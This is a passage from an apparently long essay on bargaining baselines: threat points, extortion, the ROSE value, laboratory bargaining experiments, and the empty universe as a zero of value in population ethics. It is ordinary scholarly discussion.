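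Treutlein has a second objection, which is that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and so shouldn't measure gains from a point that someone created in order to coerce them. In the example, if B knew that A would never accept less than 4, the threat would gain B nothing and could cost it a unit. This is a good reason for A to want a reputation for refusing. It is less clear that refusing is rational for an A whose reputation B has ignored, because A then has to choose between 2.5 and −3. (How often people actually turn down such deals is a question for experiments.)

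Treutlein expects threats to matter even less for the distant agents he studies, who can't communicate. But he proves that a settlement based on the threat point can be consistent with these agents' expectations about each other, because it gives each agent at least as much as its best response to the other's threat would. Ruling out threats therefore requires some principle beyond the mathematics, even for agents who can't make them.

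### Baselines that exclude threats

The most direct remedy is to assume that after a breakdown each party pursues its own aims, taking the others' actions as given. In Treutlein's example, this restores the baseline of (3, 3) and the settlement of 4 each. The rule excludes harm that B would inflict on A only to gain an advantage in bargaining, and it does so without requiring anyone to judge B's motives. It protects A less if B values A's suffering for its own sake or profits from taking what A has.

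Theorists disagree about whether the baseline should include what one party can gain by taking from another. Suppose that A and B could each settle 50 galaxies if left alone, but that B can raid A. After the raids and the costs of defence, A would have 20 galaxies and B 60, with 20 wasted. James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from the distribution that would emerge from production, predation and defence without agreed rights. People then agree to disarm because fighting is wasteful. If A and B split the 20 galaxies saved equally, A gets 30 and B gets 70. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), objects to this starting point because his proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. He removes the effects of such behaviour before bargaining begins. The baseline is then 50 galaxies each, which is also the final division.

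Buchanan and Gauthier both argue from stability. Buchanan argues that if B can get 60 galaxies by raiding, it won't respect an agreement that gives it 50. In Gauthier's story, masters offer to stop using force if their slaves keep serving them voluntarily, but once the force has stopped, the slaves have no reason to serve. Similarly, A has little reason to keep rewarding B for not raiding once B has disarmed. Which argument is right seems to depend on whether B can easily rearm. If it can, an agreement that ignores its power won't last. If it can't, an agreement that rewards its former power may not last either. Gauthier's starting point is more natural for an arbitrator who doesn't need B's consent.

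But Gauthier's proviso needs its own baseline, because "worsening" is a comparison. He compares a person's situation with what that person could expect if the other party were absent. This works when each side has its own farm or its own 50 galaxies. It works badly for galaxies that either side could settle, because each side could have had all 100 if the other were absent. The proviso therefore requires a prior rule about who may claim what.

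Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in *Coercion* (1969) when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it makes the consequences of complying better. "Expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the two standards conflict, Nozick uses the course of events that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

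That seems the right verdict on the slave owner, but the rule doesn't give us a baseline for bargaining, where every party receives proposals. If custom gives A 70 of the 100 galaxies and morality gives each side 50, then A prefers custom and B prefers morality. Using custom for A and morality for B puts the baseline at (70, 50), which adds up to 120 galaxies when there are only 100 to divide.

Stuart Armstrong reaches a related conclusion in the forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations*. He notes that every negotiator implicitly threatens to walk away, so a threat alone doesn't make something extortion. In extortion, the threatened action would leave the victim worse off than the default, and the extorter makes the threat only to get the victim to give in. This definition is clear once we know the default, but people often disagree about what the default is. For example, a photographer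 who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back at a high price looks like a blackmailer. But perhaps the couple happened to be in the background, and the photographer is charging a fee for giving up a good picture. Or perhaps the photographer has no bad intentions, but only photographers who work near popular meeting places can stay in business.

The definition also doesn't distinguish fair demands from unfair ones. Armstrong points out that, depending on the default, many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, although they were used to obtain fair treatment. So a baseline that excludes all extortion could protect an unjust status quo.

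Armstrong thinks a known default matters more than the right one, since people can adjust their plans to it. This is plausible for everyday dealings, where a clear rule about photographs lets couples and photographers take precautions. A known default helps much less with a one-time division of galaxies, where the choice of default directly changes the shares. One reader of the post suggested defining the default as what would happen if the would-be extorter believed extortion was impossible. In Treutlein's two-party example this again gives (3, 3), but applying it to the photographer requires knowing who would take pictures, and where, in a world without blackmail.

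### When two parties do better by leaving

A baseline in which everyone pursues their own aims can also fail when nobody threatens anyone. Treutlein shows this with three parties. Parties 1 and 2 can each pursue their own aims, an aim they share, or a compromise that suits party 3 as well. Party 3 cannot help the others and always adds 5 units to its own utility.

| What parties 1 and 2 do | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
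|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own aims | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Pursue their shared aim | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Adopt the compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Without any cooperation, the result is (5, 5, 15). The compromise is the Nash solution from that baseline and leaves everyone better off. But parties 1 and 2 can do better still by leaving party 3 out and pursuing their shared aim. No agreement can keep all three from leaving, because it would have to give parties 1 and 2 at least 8 each and party 3 at least the 15 it can expect if nobody cooperates. That adds up to 31, while the highest total the three can reach is 29.

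Ten of party 3's 15 units are a side effect of parties 1 and 2 working separately, so party 3 loses them as soon as the other two cooperate, even if they have no wish to harm it. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against using the outcome without cooperation as the disagreement point, at least where groups can make agreements of their own.

His replacement lets the other parties form whatever groups they like. A group may agree on anything that is efficient for its own members, even if it is bad for an outsider, but it may not hurt the outsider just to hurt it. Each party's baseline is the most it can get when the others make the worst choices for it that this rule allows. For party 3, the worst case is that parties 1 and 2 pursue their shared aim, which leaves it with 5. Parties 1 and 2 can each be sure of only 5 as well, since the other might pursue its own aims. The new baseline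 is therefore (5, 5, 5).

Treutlein proposes this baseline as a way to reach stable bargaining solutions, but it doesn't produce one in his own example. With equal weights, the Nash solution from (5, 5, 5) has parties 1 and 2 divide their efforts equally between the shared aim and the compromise. They get 7 each and party 3 gets 11, so parties 1 and 2 still gain by leaving and taking 8 each. His theorem implies only that, when the parties' contributions to each other's utility add together, at least one stable agreement exists and every stable agreement leaves each party at or above the new baseline. In the example, (8, 8, 5) is a stable agreement. To guarantee a stable outcome, we would also have to change the selection rule, for instance by considering only stable agreements.

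An arbitrator who doesn't have to worry about anyone leaving could still choose the compromise. But the arbitrator would need a view on whether party 3 is entitled to benefits it gets only while the others fail to cooperate.

### The ROSE value

Another approach is to seek a solution that responds less to threats. Treutlein refers to the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor proposed in 2022. In its basic form, the parties can pay each other, and chance decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action and pays the other party just enough to respond in the way that is best for the first mover. The other party then proposes the plan with the highest combined total, guarantees the first mover what it has already secured, and keeps the rest. Each party's ROSE value is its average result over the possible orders.

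We can apply this to Treutlein's two-party example by supposing that A and B can transfer utility like money. If B moves first, its best choice is to pursue its own aims. A would respond by pursuing its own and get 3, but if A helped, the total would be 7. B can therefore secure 4 by paying A one unit to help, which leaves A with 3. A then proposes that both help, which raises the total to 8, and keeps 4 after guaranteeing B its 4. The same reasoning gives 4 each if A moves first, so the ROSE value is 4 for each party. If B opened with harm, it could secure only 2. Using the threat point instead, with the same payments allowed, gives A 1.5 and B 6.5.

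When parties can pay each other, the ROSE value guarantees that they reach the highest possible total and that nobody gets less than they could secure alone, whatever the others did. Giving every party the power to destroy any amount of the others' utility, without losing any of its own, doesn't change the result. This is possible because the ROSE value doesn't satisfy Nash's axiom that more options never hurt.

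The idea also applies to cases without payments. Each side has a maximum, which is the most it could get without pushing the other below its fallback. With two linear views, the ROSE solution is the division at which both sides fall equally far short of their maximums. If the fallbacks are 10 galaxies for A and 60 for B, this gives the same 25–75 split as the Nash solution. But suppose that both fallbacks start at zero, and B then threatens A with something as bad for A as losing 50 galaxies, at no cost to B. The Nash solution cuts A's share from 50 galaxies to 25. The ROSE solution still gives each side 50, because each side's maximum is still all 100 galaxies. A party's fallback limits what the other can demand, so making it worse than what that party would get under the other's best division has no further effect.

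This improves on the threat point, but the guarantee covers only harm that a party can inflict regardless of what the other does. A party can still gain from threats that apply only if the other chooses certain actions, although the gain depends on what the threatening party gets out of them and no longer on how much damage they would do. When the parties can't pay each other, there can also be several ROSE solutions, and the parties then have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor did not manage to prove that a ROSE solution always exists in general games without payments.

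The ROSE value also leaves some helpful parties with very little. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away. Any payment is better for the baker than none, so under the ROSE value the customer gets the loaf for next to nothing, however much the customer wants it. The baker can recover the cost of the ingredients only by agreeing on a price before baking. Most people would call the customer's share unfair, even though nobody has made a threat.

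### What executed threats could cost

In Nash's model, rational parties foresee the settlement and never have to carry out their threats. Real parties may misjudge each other's resolve and end up carrying them out. Forethought argues that even a few executed threats could remove much of the future's value. In an ordinary trade, both sides can agree that the deal makes the world no worse, but a threat can involve creating something that the other side regards as terrible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. By Bob's standards, the world is then worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

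How much is at stake from threats depends on how heavily a view weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose that, on some view, a given amount of resources can create 100 times as much harm as good. If 99% of all resources go to what the view values and 1% to executed threats against it, the harm slightly outweighs the good (100 against 99). Forethought thinks many views are vulnerable in this way. Some give more weight to bad things in principle. Others limit how good the future can be but not how bad, and count the two separately. On some views, bad things may also take fewer resources to produce than good ones. Forethought still expects compromise to achieve most of what is valued on views that judge the future by the balance of good and bad, have an upper limit on value and don't weigh bad things very heavily, provided that executed threats use only a small share of resources.

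Forethought doesn't estimate how likely executed threats are and acknowledges it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Little has been written publicly on the subject, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. So the argument shows how large the loss could be, but not that we should expect it.

Arbitrators have a reason besides fairness between the parties to avoid the threat point. Measuring gains from that point rewards parties for preparing threats, and the more threats they prepare, the more they may end up carrying out. The views with the most to lose from an executed threat would also have the lowest baselines, so they would make the largest concessions. According to Forethought, people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A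 legal system that reliably prevented threats would solve much of this problem, but Forethought doubts that every view would accept one or that it would be stable. Views that profit from threats might demand compensation for giving up that advantage.

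## How people treat baselines in experiments

Researchers can test part of bargaining theory with small sums of money. For two parties with linear utility and equal weight, each extra unit in one side's fallback should raise its settlement by half a unit. Experimenters can set the fallbacks exactly, which nobody can do for the far future, and record what people agree to. The results show which baselines people accept as fair, but not which baseline is right, because people may accept an unfair one out of politeness or deference, and some of the experiments suggest that they do.

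### Fallbacks won by a coin toss

In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer put pairs of students in a room with a chart of payoffs. In one chart, reprinted in McAdams's (1998) review of the experiment, student A's best option paid A $11 and student B nothing, and B's best option paid B $12 and A nothing. A third option, which paid A $4 and B $10, had the largest total. A coin toss made one student the "controller", who could pick any option without the other's consent. The two could also sign an agreement to share the money differently.

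If B is the controller, the fallback is $12 for B and nothing for A, and an agreement adds $2 to the total. The Nash solution therefore gives B $13 and A $1. An even split gives each $7, which is $5 less than B could get by ignoring A. Yet across all versions of the experiment, over half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split. The students could easily find the gains from agreement, since 23 of the 24 pairs who saw the full chart chose the option with the largest total. But many controllers accepted less than their fallback, even though treating it as a floor had seemed the least controversial way to use it.

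In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether the coin toss had made an even split look fair. Some pairs again tossed a coin to decide who would be the controller, while others played Nim, a simple strategy game. The experimenters told some winners that they had earned the right to the position. McAdams gives the share of nearly even splits in each case.

| How the controller got the position | Nearly even splits |
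|---|---|
| Coin toss or game, with no statement | 61% |
| Coin toss, "earned" | 50% |
| Game, "earned" | 32% |

The statement had a clearer effect than the game. Fewer pairs split evenly when the experimenters said the winner of a coin toss had earned the position, even though the toss was decided by chance. So whether people accept a baseline depends partly on what someone in authority tells them about it. Gauthier also thought it matters how a party came by its fallback, but his test was whether the party had worsened anyone else's position, and winning at Nim doesn't show that.

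Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, report that only 4 of 22 pairs split equally when the controller had earned the position in a contest, and that controllers took $12.52 of the $14 on average. That is between the fallback of $12 and the Nash solution's $13. The average is hard to reconcile with McAdams's 32%, because if seven of the 22 controllers took $8 or less, it couldn't exceed about $12.10 even if all the others took the full $14.

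Hoffman and colleagues ran ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. Proposers who had earned their role in a current-events quiz offered less than those who got it at random. Refusal left both players with nothing in either case, so the outcome of refusing can't explain the difference. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the game but not in one that presented the division as a sale. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, which reports three later experiments, questions whether the effect exists.

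In the most anonymous experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, one person decided alone how much of $10 to leave for a stranger, and not even the experimenters could find out who had left what. Two thirds of the 36 people left nothing, and only two left half. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that sharing in such games mostly reflects what people expect others to do or think. The pairs in the 1982 experiment bargained face to face, so their even splits may show what they thought the other student would consider fair. Those splits are still evidence about which baselines people accept, but weaker evidence about what they would choose if nobody was watching.

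The size of the stakes may matter too. In a similar experiment by Harrison and McKee, which McAdams also reviews, generous divisions fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9 when the gain from agreement rose from $1 to $2. After practising under a rule that required both sides' consent, 13 of 17 controllers took at least what they could have had alone. The samples are small, but if a dollar can matter this much, we can infer little from the even splits about how parties would divide galaxies. Those parties would also be bargaining for a cause, so a delegate who gave up galaxies would be giving up something others wanted them to protect, whereas a student in these experiments gives up only their own money.

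### How far settlements follow the fallback

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied people's no-agreement payoffs, whereas Hoffman and Spitzer varied how people got them. Participants bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. In each round, a random draw gave the two sides different no-agreement payoffs, and both sides knew these payoffs and the total. Participants stated their demands simultaneously in one version and bargained without a fixed procedure in the other. In both versions, they responded about half as much as theory predicts to changes in their own no-agreement payoff, and likewise to changes in their opponent's. The weak response persisted in later rounds. It also persisted when the stakes changed moderately, which makes Harrison and McKee's result look less general.

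Suppose people divided galaxies in the same way. From a baseline of (10, 60), the Nash solution gives A 25 galaxies. With half the response that the theory predicts, A would get 37.5. The Nash solution gives the same figure from a baseline of (5, 30), so people on average bargain as if the baseline were halfway between zero and their true fallbacks. But the average may combine two groups. A's average share would also be 37.5 if half of the pairs split evenly and the other half followed the theory exactly.

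The half response can't hold for very unequal fallbacks if people insist on getting at least their fallback. From a baseline of (0, 80), it would give B only 70. In Anbarci and Feltovich's *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (2017), participants earned their fallbacks. About a quarter of the time, one side's fallback was more than half the total, so an even split would have left that side worse off than no deal. Participants still responded too little to their bargaining position. Earning a fallback therefore doesn't reliably make people exploit it fully, even if it made Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers less generous.

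Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) show that risk aversion can't explain the weak response, but concern for the other person's payoff can. If this explanation is right, the experiment isn't evidence against the Nash solution, because the solution uses utilities, and dollar payoffs leave out whatever a generous person gains from seeing the other paid. This reason for a weak response wouldn't apply to two views that place no value on each other's galaxies. The explanation is disputed, though. According to Navarro and Veszteg (2020), some researchers think bargaining experiments essentially confirm strategic theory, while others think social preferences fit the data better, and there is no consensus after half a century of work.

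Strategic theory treats an outside option, such as the other jobs that workers could take, only as a floor, although economists often use it as the baseline. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two approaches in the laboratory and found that the floor predicted the results better. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) tested both on agreements that rely on people's honesty. A version of the floor rule that allows for the temptation to break one's word clearly performed best of the paper's four models.

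These results support the floor as a prediction more than they support the strategic reasoning behind it. Someone who splits evenly unless one side would then walk out will often make the same offers as a game theorist who has worked out the equilibrium. An arbitrator who wants a division that people will accept could use either account, even though the first relies on an idea of fairness that sets the baseline at zero for both sides and the second on a calculation of power.

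### When the fallback is a forecast

In a lawsuit, the fallback is a trial, and both sides have to predict how it will end. McAdams describes an experiment by Coursey and Stanley in which pairs of students bargained anonymously over 100 tokens. If they failed to agree, a random draw with known probabilities stood in for the trial, and 40 tokens went to costs. Under one rule each side paid its own costs, and under another the loser paid all the costs.

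If the plaintiff has a 25% chance of winning and each side's own costs are 20 tokens, the loser-pays rule raises the plaintiff's expected costs to 30 and lowers the defendant's to 10, so the Nash solution moves 10 tokens to the defendant. The students' settlements moved in the predicted direction, favouring the defendant more under the loser-pays rule only when the plaintiff's chance of winning was below 50%.

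People find it harder to agree on forecasts when nobody supplies the probabilities. Loewenstein and colleagues gave students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case, assigned them to be plaintiff or defendant, and had them negotiate a settlement. If they failed to settle, a judge's award of $30,560 would apply, scaled down to a few dollars, and they would also pay legal costs. Although both sides knew they had the same testimony, the plaintiffs predicted an award that was on average $14,527 higher than the defendants predicted. Their ideas of a fair settlement differed even more, by $17,709, and this gap was slightly better at predicting which pairs would fail to settle.

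A follow-up experiment by the same researchers tested whether knowing one's side causes the problem. Among pairs of students who learned their roles before reading the case, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned them afterwards. The gap in predictions also disappeared when students learned their roles afterwards. A forecast baseline for the long-run future is open to the same bias, and sharing more evidence may not remove it, since the students had identical evidence. Getting the forecast from people who don't yet know which view it will benefit would help. That is difficult with moral views, because most people who care enough to make such a forecast already have a side.

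A default term can affect the contract people negotiate even if it doesn't determine what happens when talks fail. In Schwab's experiment, which McAdams also describes, students negotiated 108 labour contracts, and the results counted toward their grades. In some negotiations the company could move work to a non-union plant unless the contract said otherwise, and in others it could do so only if the contract allowed it. The parties were free to change this term, so according to economic theory it shouldn't affect how they divided the gains. But the union negotiators got significantly better contracts overall when the default favoured them. Each side behaved as if it had to buy the right when the default favoured the other. If this carries over to other negotiations, an arbitrator who drafts a default only as a starting point may also be setting the baseline.

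### Judging a compromise for others

The people in these experiments were bargaining for themselves. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked adults in the United States which of three proposals was the best compromise between groups they didn't belong to. Each scenario described three groups and three health proposals, which might shorten waiting times or lower the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario with groups of equal size, one proposal would save every group $51 a visit, and another would save two groups $101 and the third group $1. The second proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the first has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

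In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers favoured the product, 37 favoured the sum, and the rest went to a proposal that neither rule recommended. When participants saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers favoured the product, even when the only chart showed the sums as areas. The charts seem to have been important for understanding the task. Without them, when both rules agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) picked it, compared with 33% for random guessing.

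The main scenarios used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. Ties aside, the two rules can then disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third 1. The 51-for-everyone proposal is also the most equal one and the best for the worst-off group, so choosing it doesn't show that people care about the product as such. Moore and colleagues partly address this with a second set of scenarios, which used randomly chosen amounts and showed the same trend. They also report that participants preferred the product's recommendations to those of two other rules, one that favours the worst-off group and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

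Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its answers also favoured the product, but in the main scenarios they were mostly no better than chance when the two rules agreed. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence of how current AI systems would judge a compromise.

The study hardly addresses the choice of baseline. Moore and colleagues multiply the improvements directly, which means measuring gains from zero. They also require every improvement to be at least 1, which they say makes the disagreement point 1. If they subtracted 1 from each improvement before multiplying, the proposal that gives one group only $1 would have a product of zero. The proposal that gives everyone $51 would win either way, so the discrepancy doesn't change the result in this example. But each baseline is the same for all three groups,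 and disputes about baselines arise when the fallbacks are unequal.

Suppose that, without an agreement, the health department would adopt a plan that saves the second and third groups $50 a visit and the first group nothing. The proposal that saves everyone $51 then has gains over this plan of 51, 1 and 1, with a product of 51. If the other proposal saves the first group $1 and the others $101 each, its gains are 1, 51 and 51, with a product of 2,601. The Nash solution is now the unequal proposal. Participants who switched to it would be using the department's plan as their baseline, while those who still chose $51 for everyone would be measuring from zero or favouring equality. Varying the plan in an experiment could show how many people do each.

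## The empty universe as the zero of value

In experiments about health costs, everyone could measure savings from zero dollars. For whole worlds, the nearest equivalent seems to be an empty universe, which contains no joy, achievement, pain or injustice. Identifying it requires no forecast, and no party can make it worse by preparing a threat. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a similar zero, giving human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It rates other futures by comparing them with gambles between those two outcomes.

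### What has to be missing

An "empty" universe can mean one with no people, one with no sentient beings, or one where nobody uses any matter. A universe without people could be full of wild animals or conscious machines. One without sentient beings could still contain automatic factories that dig up planets. In a universe where nobody uses any matter, deer could still starve in a forest, unless grazing counts as use.

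What counts as an empty universe depends on the view. If only pleasure and pain count, the universe has to be free of sentient beings. On a human-centred view, it only has to be free of people. Forethought defines extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, so people who disagree about the moral value of machines will also disagree about which futures get a value of 0. On a view that values untouched nature, the empty universe must still contain undisturbed stars and planets, because nothingness would leave no nature to value.

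We can avoid most of this with a strict definition: stars and planets exist, but there are no people, no other sentient beings and no use of matter. We can identify this outcome whichever view we hold, but some views cannot rank it. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare, and an empty population has no average. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, mention that one can amend the average view so that it sometimes recommends having no population. They find it natural to allow this when resources are very scarce.

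Since people have already lived, the universe can also at most be empty from now on. This doesn't change how views that add up welfare compare options, because past lives add the same constant to each. It can matter for the average view. If 100 people have lived with an average welfare of 5, adding 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to about 1.4, so an empty future would be better on that view.

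### Where different views place it

Suppose we can either leave a universe empty or fill it with 1,000 lives. Each life contains 0.1 units of suffering, but the good things in it outweigh this, so its overall welfare is 1.

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so the lives are worth +1,000. On this view, the empty universe ranks below worlds with more happiness than suffering and above worlds with more suffering than happiness.

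Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level α, from each life before adding:

V = (u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + …

With a critical level of 2, each life counts as −1 and the total is −1,000. The empty universe is still in the middle, because its sum has no terms and equals zero at any critical level, but it now ranks above many populations of people who are glad to be alive.

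Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so the 1,000 lives are worth −100. No world ranks above the empty universe on this view, though other worlds can equal it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does suffering-focused ethics valorize the void* says that what such views value about the void "is simply its absence of suffering", and that a joyful world without suffering would also be among the best.

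On a human-centred view, the empty universe is near the bottom, with only futures of great human misery below it. The 1,000 lives are an improvement if they are human, but may be no better than emptiness if they belong to contented machines. A view that prizes untouched nature reverses much of this ranking. Forethought mentions perspectives on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as "an eternal nature preserve", while on others a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock.

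| View | Place of the empty universe | The 1,000 lives compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Middle | +1,000 |
| Critical level of 2 | Middle | −1,000 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Joint top | −100 |
| Human-centred | Near the bottom | Better if the lives are human |
| Untouched nature | Top | Worse if they disturb nature |

All the parties agree on how many people there would be, how well their lives would go and how much they would suffer. The signs differ because some views rank these lives above an empty universe (plus) and others rank them below it (minus). Setting the empty universe at 0 on every view shows this disagreement but doesn't reduce it.

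### Neutral lives and critical levels

Adding a constant to the welfare of every life changes a world's total in proportion to its population, so it can change how worlds compare, unlike adding a constant to a view's utility for every outcome. In a world of 1,000 lives, subtracting 2 from each life lowers the total by 2,000, while the empty universe stays at 0. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 2 differs from the total view by exactly this subtraction.

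Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, call a life neutral if it is as good for the person as a life without any experiences, and they follow the usual practice of giving it a welfare of 0. Other numbers work if the formulas change to match. Partha Dasgupta, for example, uses a negative number, and classical utilitarianism then no longer maximizes the plain sum of the numbers. The number is therefore a convention, but which life counts as neutral is a substantive choice. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, assume that once a neutral life has a welfare of 0, welfare levels are numerically meaningful, which is more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's method provides.

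A critical level above zero avoids what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 50 and 60,000 people each have a welfare of 1, the total view favours the larger population by 60,000 to 50,000. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population is worth 48,000 and the larger one −60,000. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given several other conditions, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires a positive critical level.

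The drawback is that the world in the example, at −1,000, would be worse than an empty one even though all 1,000 people in it would have lives worth living. Blackorby and colleagues accept this because people who never exist have no interests, so nobody loses by not being created.

A positive critical level doesn't imply that we should empty a universe that already has people in it. Blackorby and colleagues describe two people with lifetime welfare of 4 and 1, and a critical level of 2. The total value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If ending the second person's life early reduced their lifetime welfare to 0, the total would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. If they had never been born, it would be 2. Similarly, cutting the 1,000 lives short at a lifetime welfare of 0 would have a value of −2,000, which is worse than letting them continue and far worse than never creating them. Extinction therefore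 can't be treated as equivalent to the empty universe if it would kill existing people.

John Broome also separates two levels that are easy to confuse. According to a review of his book *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, zero welfare at a given time is the level at which going on living would be neither better nor worse for you. The neutral level for adding a life is the lifetime welfare at which creating a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Bykvist (2007) points out that Broome explicitly denies that a life at this second level is neutral for the person who lives it.

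Broome's chapter *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004) argues from assumptions made earlier in the book that there is only one such level. This conflicts with the common intuition that adding people is generally neutral. For example, if 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 and 1,000 lives with a welfare of 5 were each exactly as good as an empty universe, the two populations would be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

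Even people who agree on the total view can disagree about where a neutral life lies in practice. Surveys often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026), it isn't obvious where the neutral point lies on this scale, or how to set it. A neutral point of 5 implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the many people who report less than 5, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no reported level is worse than neutral. A programme that gives 1,000 people another year of life at a satisfaction of 4 is worth −1,000 if the neutral point is 5 and +4,000 if it is 0. Setting the point too high will therefore lead a charity to favour improving lives over saving them, and setting it too low will lead it to favour saving lives over improving them.

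### A unit measured from emptiness

If every view can identify the empty universe, it may seem natural to use it for the unit as well. Each view's utilities would then run from 0 at emptiness to 1 at the view's best outcome:

û(x) = (u(x) − u(empty)) / (u(best) − u(empty)).

Under negative utilitarianism, the empty universe is a best outcome, so the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Forethought says in a footnote that one can fix a scale by assigning values to two strictly ranked outcomes, but here the empty universe and the best outcome are tied.

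The problem begins before the denominator reaches zero. Forethought observes that a view that counts all suffering, but counts happiness only up to a limit, approaches strict negative utilitarianism as the limit falls. If the limit is 100 units of happiness, one unit of suffering counts as 0.01 after normalization. If the limit is 1, it counts as 1, and if the limit is 0.01, it counts as 100. The view's judgement of suffering stays the same, but that judgement gets more influence as the limit falls, and its influence becomes infinite when the limit reaches zero.

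Measuring from emptiness down to the worst outcome avoids this for negative utilitarianism, but it fails in the same way for views that count only good things, such as works of art or scientific discoveries. On those views nothing is worse than emptiness, so the denominator is again zero. Other views have no worst outcome, because any amount of suffering could be doubled. The distance from emptiness to the worst is then infinite, and dividing by it would reduce every ordinary difference to zero. Using the worst available outcome instead would make the unit depend on the extremes of what is possible, as it did when one hopeless grant application changed Abdullah's choice.

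The choice between the two units can also decide the result when both are well defined. Forethought gives an example with equal credence in three utilitarian views. Value is unbounded on the first, bounded above and below on the second, and bounded only above on the third. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a pleasant future confined to our solar system is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

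A cautious option offers a 90% chance of the pleasant future, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A riskier option offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, assumed to be the worst feasible future. The table gives each option's average value over the three views. Each row uses different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

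| Unit | Cautious option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus empty | 0.53 | −333 |
| Empty minus worst | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Best minus worst | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the first unit, the negative value that the third view assigns to dystopia outweighs everything else. With the second, dystopia counts as −1 on every view, and the riskier option wins. The last row shows range normalization, which doesn't use the empty universe.

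Forethought calls the choice to fix the views' values at extinction and the best feasible future "entirely arbitrary". It rejects all three units because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. For an unbounded view, the best and worst possible futures became correspondingly more extreme. Dividing by either distance would have cut the weight of that view's existing concerns to less than a billionth, although nothing about those concerns had changed. Forethought finds variance normalization more plausible, but the same objection seems to apply to it, because a larger universe also spreads out the utilities of an unbounded view.

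The alternative is to compare pairs of views directly. Forethought suggests that total and negative utilitarianism plausibly agree on how bad suffering is and differ only about whether happiness can make up for it. If so, the +1,000 and the −100 in the example are already in the same units. The sum rule then favours creating the 1,000 lives unless negative utilitarianism has more than ten elevenths of the weight. Range normalization over just these two options would give both views an equal stake, so whichever had more weight would win. Direct comparison seems better here because it uses what the two views have in common. But it doesn't help with a view that prizes untouched nature, because that view may assign no value to suffering or happiness.

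### Whether zero must mean the same to every view

One might still argue that zero should mean the same thing in every value system. If "good" and "bad" mean anything, the line between them can't depend on whose values we are describing, and an empty universe seems to lie on that line.

Utilities derived from choices among lotteries have no privileged zero, so they don't support treating the empty universe as the zero of value. We can subtract a constant from each view's utilities so that the empty universe gets 0, but we could do the same for the world as it was last Tuesday. We can identify that outcome on every view too, and nobody would conclude from this that it has neutral value.

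A defender of the common zero can reply that a ranking leaves out whether any of the options are good. The two people discussed earlier made identical choices over every lottery, although only one of them had any good options. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly warns that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible one may sound hollow or neutral, even though the joy and freedom in it could be entirely real and far greater than anything the world has known.

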